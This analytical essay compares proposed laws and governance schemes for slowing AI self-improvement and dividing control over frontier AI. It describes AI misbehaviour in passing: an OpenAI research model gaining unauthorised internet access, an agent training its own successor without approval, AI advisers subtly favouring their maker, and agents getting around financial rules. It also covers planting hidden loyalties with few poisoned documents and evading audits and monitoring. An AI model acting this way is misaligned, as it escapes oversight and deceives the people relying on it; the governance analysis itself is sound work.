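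A waiting period sets a legal minimum for what Ord calls the generation time of the feedback loop. Even if training were instant, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year, a 60-day wait about six, and Anthropic's 14 days about 26.

The delay would be modest, because researchers would continue with a model that is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that if the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, however small, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. It would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The two estimates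 roughly agree, but both come from models built by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so they are not independent.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds Anthropic's offer to wait almost absurdly small. In his example, Claude needs six more generations to reach a decisive level of capability, and the waits add up to 84 days.

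The phrase "significantly greater" also leaves a loophole. A developer could improve its model in ten small steps, none of them significant, and never have to wait.

A California bill would close that loophole for small steps. Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the delay runs from the last time the developer changed the model's weights. Until it ends, the developer may only train the model, evaluate it, serve it to customers, or use it for safety and security. Starting the delay there creates a new problem, because retraining a model to fix a dangerous flaw would restart it.

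SB 27 would also limit the share of compute that a developer may use for frontier research, including for the agents that do it. Both limits would start on 1 April 2027. They would cover developers that have spent over $1 billion on such research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ calculations. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the bill sets minimum spending on safety and could lead to limits on capabilities themselves. Both reviews support the bill, and Lifland and colleagues advised one of the organisations sponsoring it. SB 11, another California bill introduced at the same time, would impose a moratorium.

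### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three main federal bills with a Republican backer, Representative Celeste Maloy. She and the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and a draft on 2 December, Targeted News Service reported. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies use them internally or release them. The models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release.

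Hashim and colleagues call the bill the first to deal directly with recursive self-improvement. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, limit how fast a developer's models improve or how much the developer puts into building them. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The bill does not impose that ban itself, and a future administration could set strict limits, weak ones or none.

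*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, proposes civil penalties for developers that break the rules and a government power to stop a model in an emergency. The emergency power would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. METR estimated that the speed of progress at Anthropic had doubled. If that speed held, the company would make about as much progress in those 18 months as it would have made in three years at the old pace.

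### Bans

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause all advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office. A new cabinet-level agency would monitor frontier systems from development onwards and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who break the ban and a "corporate death penalty" for companies that do.

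Their definition of superintelligence is broader than the usual one. It covers AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) says the bill would outlaw some systems before they reach that level, if they have any of its listed "precursor" traits. Common Dreams lists the ability to subvert shutdown commands among the prohibited capabilities. A test for this ability would be easier to write than a test for general superiority to people, but a developer might not discover the ability until it had finished training the model and had therefore already built an illegal system.

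The bill had not become law by December, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) found its support unclear from the start. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, Reason reported. Such a ban would target the process instead of the finished system, so it could apply long before superintelligence exists.

On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen filed a lawsuit in San Francisco to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite statements by the companies' own leaders about the danger to humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). If they won, a judge would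 have to decide what counts as developing an advanced model without a statute that defines it.

### What each rule would catch

Three things that the made-up developer Alder might do show how much the definitions matter.

- **Coding assistant:** an engineer asks Alder's agent to write code that filters training data, then reads the code before using it.
- **Automated tuning:** a program trains a small model 500 times with different settings, such as how far each example shifts the weights, and keeps the best. This needs no language model, and engineers have done it for many years.
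- **Successor training:** an agent chooses the data, launches the training run, tests the new model and hands its own job over to it, without anyone's approval.

The table applies each rule as its sponsors or reviewers describe it, and later drafts could change the answers.

| Rule | Coding assistant | Automated tuning | Successor training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
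| FRONTIER Act | Allowed unless the regulator blocks the model | Allowed | Allowed unless the regulator blocks the model |
| MONITOR Act | Needs approval if Alder releases it | Allowed | Apparently allowed if Alder keeps both models internal |
| Amodei's wait | Forbidden for this work while its model is new | Allowed, unless a new model runs it | Forbidden while the agent's model is new, then allowed |
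| SB 27 | As above, and uses up part of the compute cap | Uses up part of the compute cap | As for the coding assistant |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Allowed once the model passes its tests | Allowed within any limits on inputs | CAISI could forbid it |
| Casar's narrower ban | Depends on the definition | Depends on the definition | Forbidden |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Forbidden if the model matches people broadly; otherwise allowed after the pause | Allowed after the pause | As for the coding assistant |

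Amodei's 90-day wait would only limit how often AI could build its own successors without human intervention or understanding. This is the most worrying case, and he describes the wait as a way to prevent it, calling it "full RSI". Preventing it would require his other principles, particularly the power to block training.

The effect of the narrower ban depends on how Congress defines recursive self-improvement. Under Ord's broad definition, the ban could outlaw the coding assistants that most AI engineers now use. Anthropic's definition requires full autonomy, so a ban based on it would outlaw nothing the company was doing in mid-2026. Amodei makes a similar point, describing a spectrum that starts with mundane uses such as writing code to filter data.

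A law could require human approval, but a company could comply by paying someone to approve everything without reviewing it. A requirement that staff understand the work, as in Bodkin and colleagues' comprehension audits, would be harder to fake. The law could also limit inputs such as compute, as SB 27 does. Inspectors can measure inputs more easily, but limiting them restricts harmless tuning as well as dangerous automation.

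Exceptions for safety research make it even harder to tell which work a rule restricts. Anthropic's automated researchers worked on a safety problem, but a method that gets better results from weak supervision might also make the next model more capable. Under a waiting period, someone would have to decide whether a new model should be allowed to do that work.

### What inspectors could check

Inspectors visiting a data centre could count the chips, measure their electricity use and examine how they are connected. A large pre-training run needs thousands of chips that exchange data constantly for weeks, so its power use and network traffic are distinctive. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a copy of the weights they are working on. The developer would then have to show inspectors a record of the training that produced those weights.

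This is still much harder than counting missiles. A missile silo has one purpose, and a satellite can photograph it. A satellite can see a large data centre too, but it looks the same from above whether a developer is using it to answer customers' questions or to train a banned model. A developer can also copy a finished model's weights to another country in a few hours.

The smallest illegal training run also gets easier to hide every year. If software efficiency keeps tripling each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would in two years take about 11,000 chips and the same training time.

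Automated research might not involve a large training run. Millions of agents writing code and running small experiments could look much like millions of agents working for customers. To enforce a waiting period, inspectors would need the developer's own records, because only those show when each model's weights were last changed and which model handled each internal request.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest starting with how developers divide their compute. Each developer would regularly disclose how much it uses for customers, safety work and research on new capabilities, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. In their example, a developer cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share for customers from 19% to 51%. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would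 delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. That is longer than any delay Lifland expects from Amodei's wait.

Auditors could check such disclosures by sampling. If a developer mislabelled 1% of its computing jobs, an auditor who examined 300 random jobs would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Sampling works only for data centres the auditor knows about. A developer could also disguise its research by running it through a friendly company set up as a "customer".

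A pause would have to overcome the same problems, and Anthropic's stated position offers little support for one. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but nobody outside the company could verify whether that condition had been met. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its earlier unilateral commitments to pause, as critics pointed out in a statement that The Next Web reported in November.

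### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its AI development twice in 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, it announced a two-week halt on 18 August to some reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, the company's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

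These pauses are evidence that a company will sometimes stop while its rivals keep going. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had reported in July that slowing down alone would put any developer at too great a disadvantage. In such a dilemma, every company might prefer a general slowdown to a race, but each gains by racing whatever the others do. OpenAI stopped anyway, and the changes it made will stay in place after the pause ends.

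But the September pause lasted only 11 days, and the problem that caused it threatened OpenAI itself. OpenAI also decided what to stop and when to resume. None of this shows that a company would stop for six months because its research was advancing too quickly.

Anthropic's delay differs slightly because the company says no incident caused it. It moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January at the earliest, and used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security problems in its systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Because research continued in the meantime, Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates this figure.

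### Talks between the United States and China

A national law can't bind developers in other countries, so several proposals call for an international agreement. Governments have made little progress towards one. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel would help if a runaway system in one country attacked computers in the other, but it does not commit either government to any limits on AI.

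Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for AI to stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement of this agreement. Even if both countries kept to the agreement, they could still automate AI research.

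Amodei and Lifland disagree about what the United States should do without a treaty. Amodei supports slower AI development with tight export controls, and appears to think a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the pause is serious, and then try to negotiate. If talks failed, he would have research resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

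The disagreement depends largely on how long safety research will take, which nobody knows. Parekh reports that Amodei puts America's lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months. A 60-to-90-day wait that delayed the most capable AI by five months could use up much of that lead, unless China also slowed down. China might slow down somewhat without an agreement, because its developers learn from American models and need a stronger model to distil.

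### Which way each rule shifts power

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping regulation to suit itself (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic was one of the leaders when it called for preparations to slow down, as Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* observed in June. Thompson's *Frontier Overhangs* (2026) allows that calls for a slower pace may be sincere but points out that extra time would also give frontier developers a strategic benefit.

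The best evidence for the charge is a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published in October. The bill would have let the government block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

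The November plan fits the charge less well. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want a single weak national law and protection from lawsuits, and Amodei asks for neither. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter rules in most areas and says that obeying the law should not protect a company from liability. His rules would also apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Other supporters of regulation want the companies kept out of rule-making altogether. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups insisted that the government, not AI companies, should set the standards.

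Whether a waiting period preserves the leader's lead depends on which models it covers. Suppose Alder finishes a much stronger model on 1 January and a rival finishes an equally good one on 1 April. If a 90-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, Alder has to wait and its rival does not, so both start using their models for research on 1 April and Alder loses its lead. If the wait applies to any model much stronger than the same company's last one, both companies wait and Alder stays three months ahead. Anthropic's own 14-day version applies only to models that advance the frontier.

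A cap on the share of compute a developer can use for research favours companies with many customers. Under a 15% cap, a developer with a million chips could use 150,000 for research, and one with 200,000 chips could use only 30,000. A company that had put nearly all its chips into research would have to cut back sharply, while a company like Google could raise its limit by serving more customers. SB 27 exempts developers that spend less than $1 billion a year, but a growing challenger would become subject to the cap just as it started to compete.

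Rules on internal use can also shift power towards outsiders. Under SB 27, Alder could sell a new model during the delay but not use it for frontier research. A smaller developer below the spending threshold might be able to use the model before Alder's researchers could, unless Alder's terms of service or software stopped it. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, has proposed that developers should have to release a model to the public before using it for AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, worries that this would create perverse incentives. For example, a developer in a hurry would have a reason to release a dangerous model early.

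Stricter rules also make cheating more valuable. If every honest developer stopped, a secret project could take the lead with a model that would be unremarkable today. The most likely cheater would be a government or a company with a government's protection, because it would have the chips and little fear of prison. Sanders and Casar propose seeking agreements with other countries and using export controls against those that refuse. Export controls can slow a rival, but other countries can't use them to check whether it is complying.

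All the federal bills would give officials more power over the companies, and the June orders showed how abruptly officials can use such power. Amodei therefore wants a well-defined administrative process for blocking models, and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise due process. Lifland doubts that any process could avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so poor. He still supports giving the government this power because the alternative is letting companies judge the risks of their own products.

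A ban might not apply to the government. The ban described in Sanders and Casar's summary would forbid any "person or entity" to develop superintelligence, and the summary mentions no exception for the armed forces. If Congress added an exception for national security, the military could become the only body in the country allowed to build the most powerful AI.

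## Proposals to divide control among several parties

If Congress banned superintelligence but exempted the armed forces, they alone would control the most powerful AI in the country. Other proposals let development continue but try to ensure that nobody can direct it alone. Each proposal divides only some kinds of control. For example, a rule requiring two people to approve any change to a model does not affect who may use it.

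### Approval by several people inside a company

In its report on coups, Forethought recommends that AI companies divide the work of building a model among separate teams and keep different people in charge of each stage, even after AI can do all the work. For example, the team that prepares the training data might not have the authority to launch the training run. Several people would review all the code and approve any use of a model without safeguards. Jobs that use a lot of compute would require more people to sign off, because they could give a model a hidden loyalty too sophisticated for others to detect. After training, the company would take a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and store copies in several safe places.

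These measures divide the power to change a model. They mainly restrain executives and senior engineers, who might otherwise demand special access.

Requiring a second reviewer's approval adds little protection unless that reviewer is independent. If two reviewers each have a 60% chance of noticing a harmful change and work independently, the chance that at least one notices it is 84%. If both rely on the same AI tool to read the code, the chance is closer to 60%, and if someone has tampered with that tool, both may miss the change.

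Approvals also take time. Technical staff often retrain models during research, and any retraining could produce a model that ignores its rules. If every small experiment needed two signatures, people would soon sign without reading. Forethought suggests instead that companies allow ambiguous work by default but log it, so that reviewers can later compare it with each person's official duties. This takes less time than requiring approval in advance, but reviewers may discover a harmful change only after the model is in use.

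Banerjee and Aarne consider such defences badly underdeveloped and doubt that market incentives alone will produce them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists preventing dangerous use of its models "within Anthropic itself" as a goal, but a company can abandon its own goals unless a contract or law requires it to keep them.

### Published rules and AI that refuses unlawful orders

Some developers publish the rules they want their models to follow. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* is central to Claude's training and overrides the company's other guidance. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay from the California Law Review, points out that the constitution tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself".

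When a company publishes the rules for its model, customers and journalists can also see what the model is for. They can compare its behaviour with the rules, which restrains a company that cares about its reputation. But Anthropic warns that training may not produce the behaviour described in Claude's constitution, and the company can also rewrite that document. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, notes that the constitution does not specify who must approve amendments, though he thinks it is much too early to make amending it difficult. An essay in Lawfare objects to treating Claude as a good person, because the power lies with the company that builds, configures and sells it.

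A company cannot easily rewrite the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents should serve the people they work for but refuse to break important laws for them. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would hurt the people they work for. The idea comes from the law of agency, which assumes that people who act for others must still obey the law themselves (*The Law-Following AI Framework*, 2025). Under the proposal, AI agents would have legal duties but would not need any rights.

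*Law-Following AI* makes its strongest case for government work, where the threat of punishment is weak because officials and the state often have immunity from lawsuits. For this reason, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want governments to verify that agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them any power. This would divide the power to use AI, because a leader could direct a government's agents only within limits set by legislatures and courts.

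The proposal could fail in several ways. Some customers would prefer henchmen, so developers would have a commercial reason to sell them. A ruler who controls the legislature can make an abuse legal. Existing law also has gaps. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) gives the example of many AI agents learning to get around rules designed to stop people from manipulating financial markets. Many laws depend on what a person intended, a test that is hard to apply to an AI system.

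Someone also has to decide what an ambiguous law or rule means. Forethought considers three options and finds a danger in each. If AI follows the intent of whoever wrote the rule, that person could have intentions that nobody else can see in the text. If AI defers to a committee, the committee could use the AI to stage a coup. A supreme court can't do this today because soldiers would ignore a ruling that put judges in charge of the country. If AI relies on its own reading, it may act on a loophole. Forethought therefore recommends testing models on a very large number of strange cases before anyone relies on the models.

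### A secret order from the chief executive

Suppose the head of Alder, the made-up developer, wants the next version of its agent to favour her other companies whenever it advises a government on what to buy. She doesn't want anyone outside Alder to know. She could order engineers or one of Alder's agents to add suitable examples to the training data. Or she could wait until testers have approved the model and replace its weights with an altered version. The table shows how each safeguard would work if she left it in place.

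| Safeguard | She orders engineers to do it | She tells an agent to do it | She replaces the weights after testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by two people outside her control | Stops it if they recognise the data | Stops it if they recognise the data | Stops it if replacing weights also needs approval |
| Published behaviour rules | Give the engineers grounds to refuse | May make the agent refuse | Do not stop it |
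| Agents that obey the law | No effect | Stop it only if the agent recognises something illegal | No effect |
| Agents that refuse to plant secret loyalties | No effect | Stop it unless she hides the purpose or uses a version without safeguards | No effect |
| Fingerprint of the weights | No effect, because it records the altered model | No effect, for the same reason | Reveals it if someone checks |
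| Audit with access to weights and training data | May reveal it | May reveal it | No effect unless auditors test the model again |

Reviewers have a hard job because someone trying to plant a hidden loyalty in a model may need very little data. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple hidden trigger in models of very different sizes. A broader loyalty might take more, but reviewers would still be looking for a few documents in an enormous collection.

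A law-following agent might not stop her either. Deceiving a government customer could be fraud, but Forethought points out that planting a secret loyalty may not itself be illegal, and therefore wants a separate rule against it. Even with that rule, the agent has to recognise what she is doing. She could hide it by asking one agent for case studies about her companies and another to add them to a dataset. She could also describe the work as practice for auditors, who do train models with hidden loyalties to test their methods.

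An outside audit would help only if the auditors had enough access. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, most outside auditors can only question a model. In the 2025 auditing exercise, only the team with that restriction failed to find the hidden aim.

If she can dismiss the approvers, exempt herself from monitoring and choose the auditors, she can get around every safeguard in the table. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* lists the ability to bypass security and monitoring as a reason to worry about senior executives. Someone outside her authority therefore has to insist on the safeguards. A government buying the agent could make them a condition of its contract and send its own inspectors, so that removing the safeguards would lose Alder the sale. That would not help if the government's own leaders wanted the change.

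### Several suppliers and wider access

Governments can limit the damage from a compromised model by buying AI from several companies. Forethought recommends this especially for autonomous weapons, so that company leaders who secretly altered their own company's weapons would not control enough weapons to stage a coup. This protection fails if all the suppliers use the same developer's AI to design or operate their weapons, since that developer could then compromise all of them. Forethought therefore also wants the underlying AI to come from several developers.

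Even a third of an automated army might be enough for a coup, since small forces have succeeded when nobody else intervened. The rest of the army would protect the government only if its commanders were willing and able to use it against the plotters. So Forethought also proposes dividing command among many officers, or requiring several people to approve orders to large groups of weapons, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders. Human-controlled off-switches that do not depend on the AI's judgement would be a last defence.

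Buying from several suppliers also has a drawback, because a government can choose the most obedient one if their products are interchangeable. Anthropic's refusal to alter its product for the Pentagon mattered more because the product was hard to replace. A rule that agents must obey the law would therefore have to apply to every supplier.

Other proposals would give strong AI to the institutions that supervise governments and companies. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments buy AI tools to strengthen the checks between their branches. They also want citizens and civil society to have timely access to AI that can detect, document and contest unlawful uses of AI. Forethought would give trusted outsiders the same level of access as the head of state and the developer's executives. These outsiders would include legislators from several parties, auditors, journalists and officials from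 friendly countries.

Shared access to AI restrains anyone who would otherwise have sole use of it. But Forethought warns that sharing access may achieve little if the compute stays concentrated. Suppose a parliamentary committee and a ministry have the same model, but the committee can run 100 copies and the ministry a million. The committee could check a few decisions closely, while the ministry could produce new ones much faster than anyone could read them. The committee would also be in a weak position if it had to investigate the company that supplied its model.

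### Open weights and public compute

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone with suitable hardware the power to use and change the model, and protects them from a shutdown like that of Anthropic's best models in June 2026. Auditors can also examine the weights without asking permission, but they still cannot see the training data or the developer's internal models.

Open release restrains both companies and governments, but it is irreversible and hard to apply selectively. Forethought proposes making general planning and strategy abilities public wherever possible, giving strong hacking abilities first to people who defend critical systems, and limiting military research abilities to a few government bodies. But one model can have all of these abilities. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3, for example, got both a capable general assistant and strong hacking skills. A company that sells access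 to its model can block some uses and allow others, but it then keeps control of the model.

Governments could wait to publish a model's weights until defenders had used it to repair important software. This would reduce the danger but would leave the public further behind. Open release also gives less advanced developers a better starting point, which could add to the pressure on leading developers to hurry.

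Public compute would let outside researchers do more with these models. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could allocate compute to safety research and to beneficial uses that the market does not support well enough, such as finding treatments for neglected diseases. A public centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents would have about 0.6% of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, far too little to compete with it in research. But the centre could support many experiments of the kind that Anthropic's automated researchers ran for $18,000, and test models for hidden loyalties.

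Public compute is therefore more useful for checking the leading developers than for competing with them. It could fail as a check if officials gave it only to friendly researchers, or if researchers had chips but no access to the models that most needed checking.

### One joint project or several rivals

Some people instead propose merging the leading developers into one project and dividing control inside it. This would end the race between them and might leave more time for safety work. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds the effect on the race with China unclear. Pooling chips could give the United States a larger lead and so more room to slow down later. But China might merge its own developers in response, and pausing would be politically hard for a project founded to beat China. A single project could probably have better security, but it would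 also attract more serious attacks.

The main drawback of merging the projects is that power would be more concentrated. Rival developers have the expertise and the motive to expose each other's misconduct, and competition pushes them to sell their best models. A single project would face neither pressure and would probably work very closely with the government. Its founders could set rules that let many companies sell versions of its models or that forbid it to lobby politicians. But without competitors, the project could abandon those rules and survive, whereas a company with rivals loses customers if it stops offering good products. Forethought tentatively concludes that merging the projects would probably do more harm than good.

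An international project would try to prevent any one government from controlling the AI it builds. One model is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, which could have built a system alone, started in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes. Important decisions also needed 12.5% from other members, which gave America's allies some influence. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the European members could not block them forever.

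Intelsat's satellites reached every continent by 1969. In 1973, a permanent agreement capped the American share of the votes at 40%. Intelsat later faced growing competition and became a private company in 2001.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to AI. The paper is a work in progress, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and pay one or more companies to develop the AI. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most matters alone. Releasing weights, deploying a model or changing its basic goals would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

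With nine founders, any four could block a major decision, and so could the United States alone. The other eight founders would have 15% of the votes between them. If all nine agreed, their 67% would be just enough to pass a major decision without anyone else.

The project would also use technical measures to divide control. If the technology allowed, it would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down.

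These measures might not stop a determined attempt by the United States to take over. To run the model, the project has to decrypt the weights in some form, and someone with physical control of the data centre might then copy them or disconnect the switches. If any one government could use the switches to shut everything down, it could threaten to do so to get its way, but if six had to agree, the United States would need only three allies to prevent a shutdown.

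Intelsat's members could also renegotiate because no member could use satellites to overpower the others. Forethought's proposal would allow up to five years after AGI is developed to agree on permanent terms. By then, a country that had seized the system might have no reason to bargain.

The 2026 paper tentatively favors an international project over the realistic alternatives, while the 2024 paper leaned against merging Western developers. They differ partly because the newer proposal includes several governments that can restrain the United States. Abuse of concentrated power is still one of the 2026 paper's main concerns, so the case for the project depends heavily on whether those governments could enforce their votes.

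### Wide access or a few closely watched holders

All these choices involve the same disagreement about how many parties should have the strongest AI. People who fear a seizure of power want more parties to have it, because each can expose or resist the others, while people who fear misuse want fewer, because any holder could be robbed of it or cause harm with it. Having more developers near the frontier could also speed up the race between them.

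Suppose each holder has a 2% chance per year of leaking a dangerous model. The chance of at least one leak in a year is about 6% with three holders and about 45% with 30. But a plotter who needs a majority must win over two of the three holders, or 16 of the 30. Whether three or 30 holders would be better depends on how much harm a leak would do and how likely anyone is to attempt a takeover, and nobody has good estimates of either.

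When only a few parties hold control, regulators can supervise them more easily, but those parties may also capture the regulators. In a hypothetical scenario, 80,000 Hours describes a government council that takes over all American AI development. The leading company holds only three of the nine seats, but it supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. The advisers subtly favour the company, and the other members cannot detect this with their weaker models.

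Forethought argues that the risk of a coup is highest when one party alone holds a dangerous ability, and that sharing the ability with a few trusted parties can greatly reduce that risk without giving it to everyone. For AI research, it proposes sharing the strongest tools with employees from several teams, auditors and public testing bodies. No small group of executives would have better models or more compute than the rest. This is a sensible compromise, but it depends on the auditors staying independent.

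Letting several parties inspect an AI system is less risky than letting several parties use it. Two auditors and a legislature's experts can inspect a training run without any of them getting a copy of the model. If they keep technical details secret, they also do little to help competitors.

A government with the power to stop AI development could abuse it by slowing every company but a favoured one, a danger that Chan and colleagues warn of. It could do this without banning anything. Suppose an agency has to approve each new model before its developer can use it for research. If the agency approved one company's models in a week and took 90 days over everyone else's, that company, call it Alder, would gain almost three months on its rivals with each model, and officials could give a technical reason for every delay. Published criteria, fixed deadlines and a right of appeal would make this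 harder. Judges would also need their own experts to assess the agency's reasons, along with AI tools that Alder did not supply.
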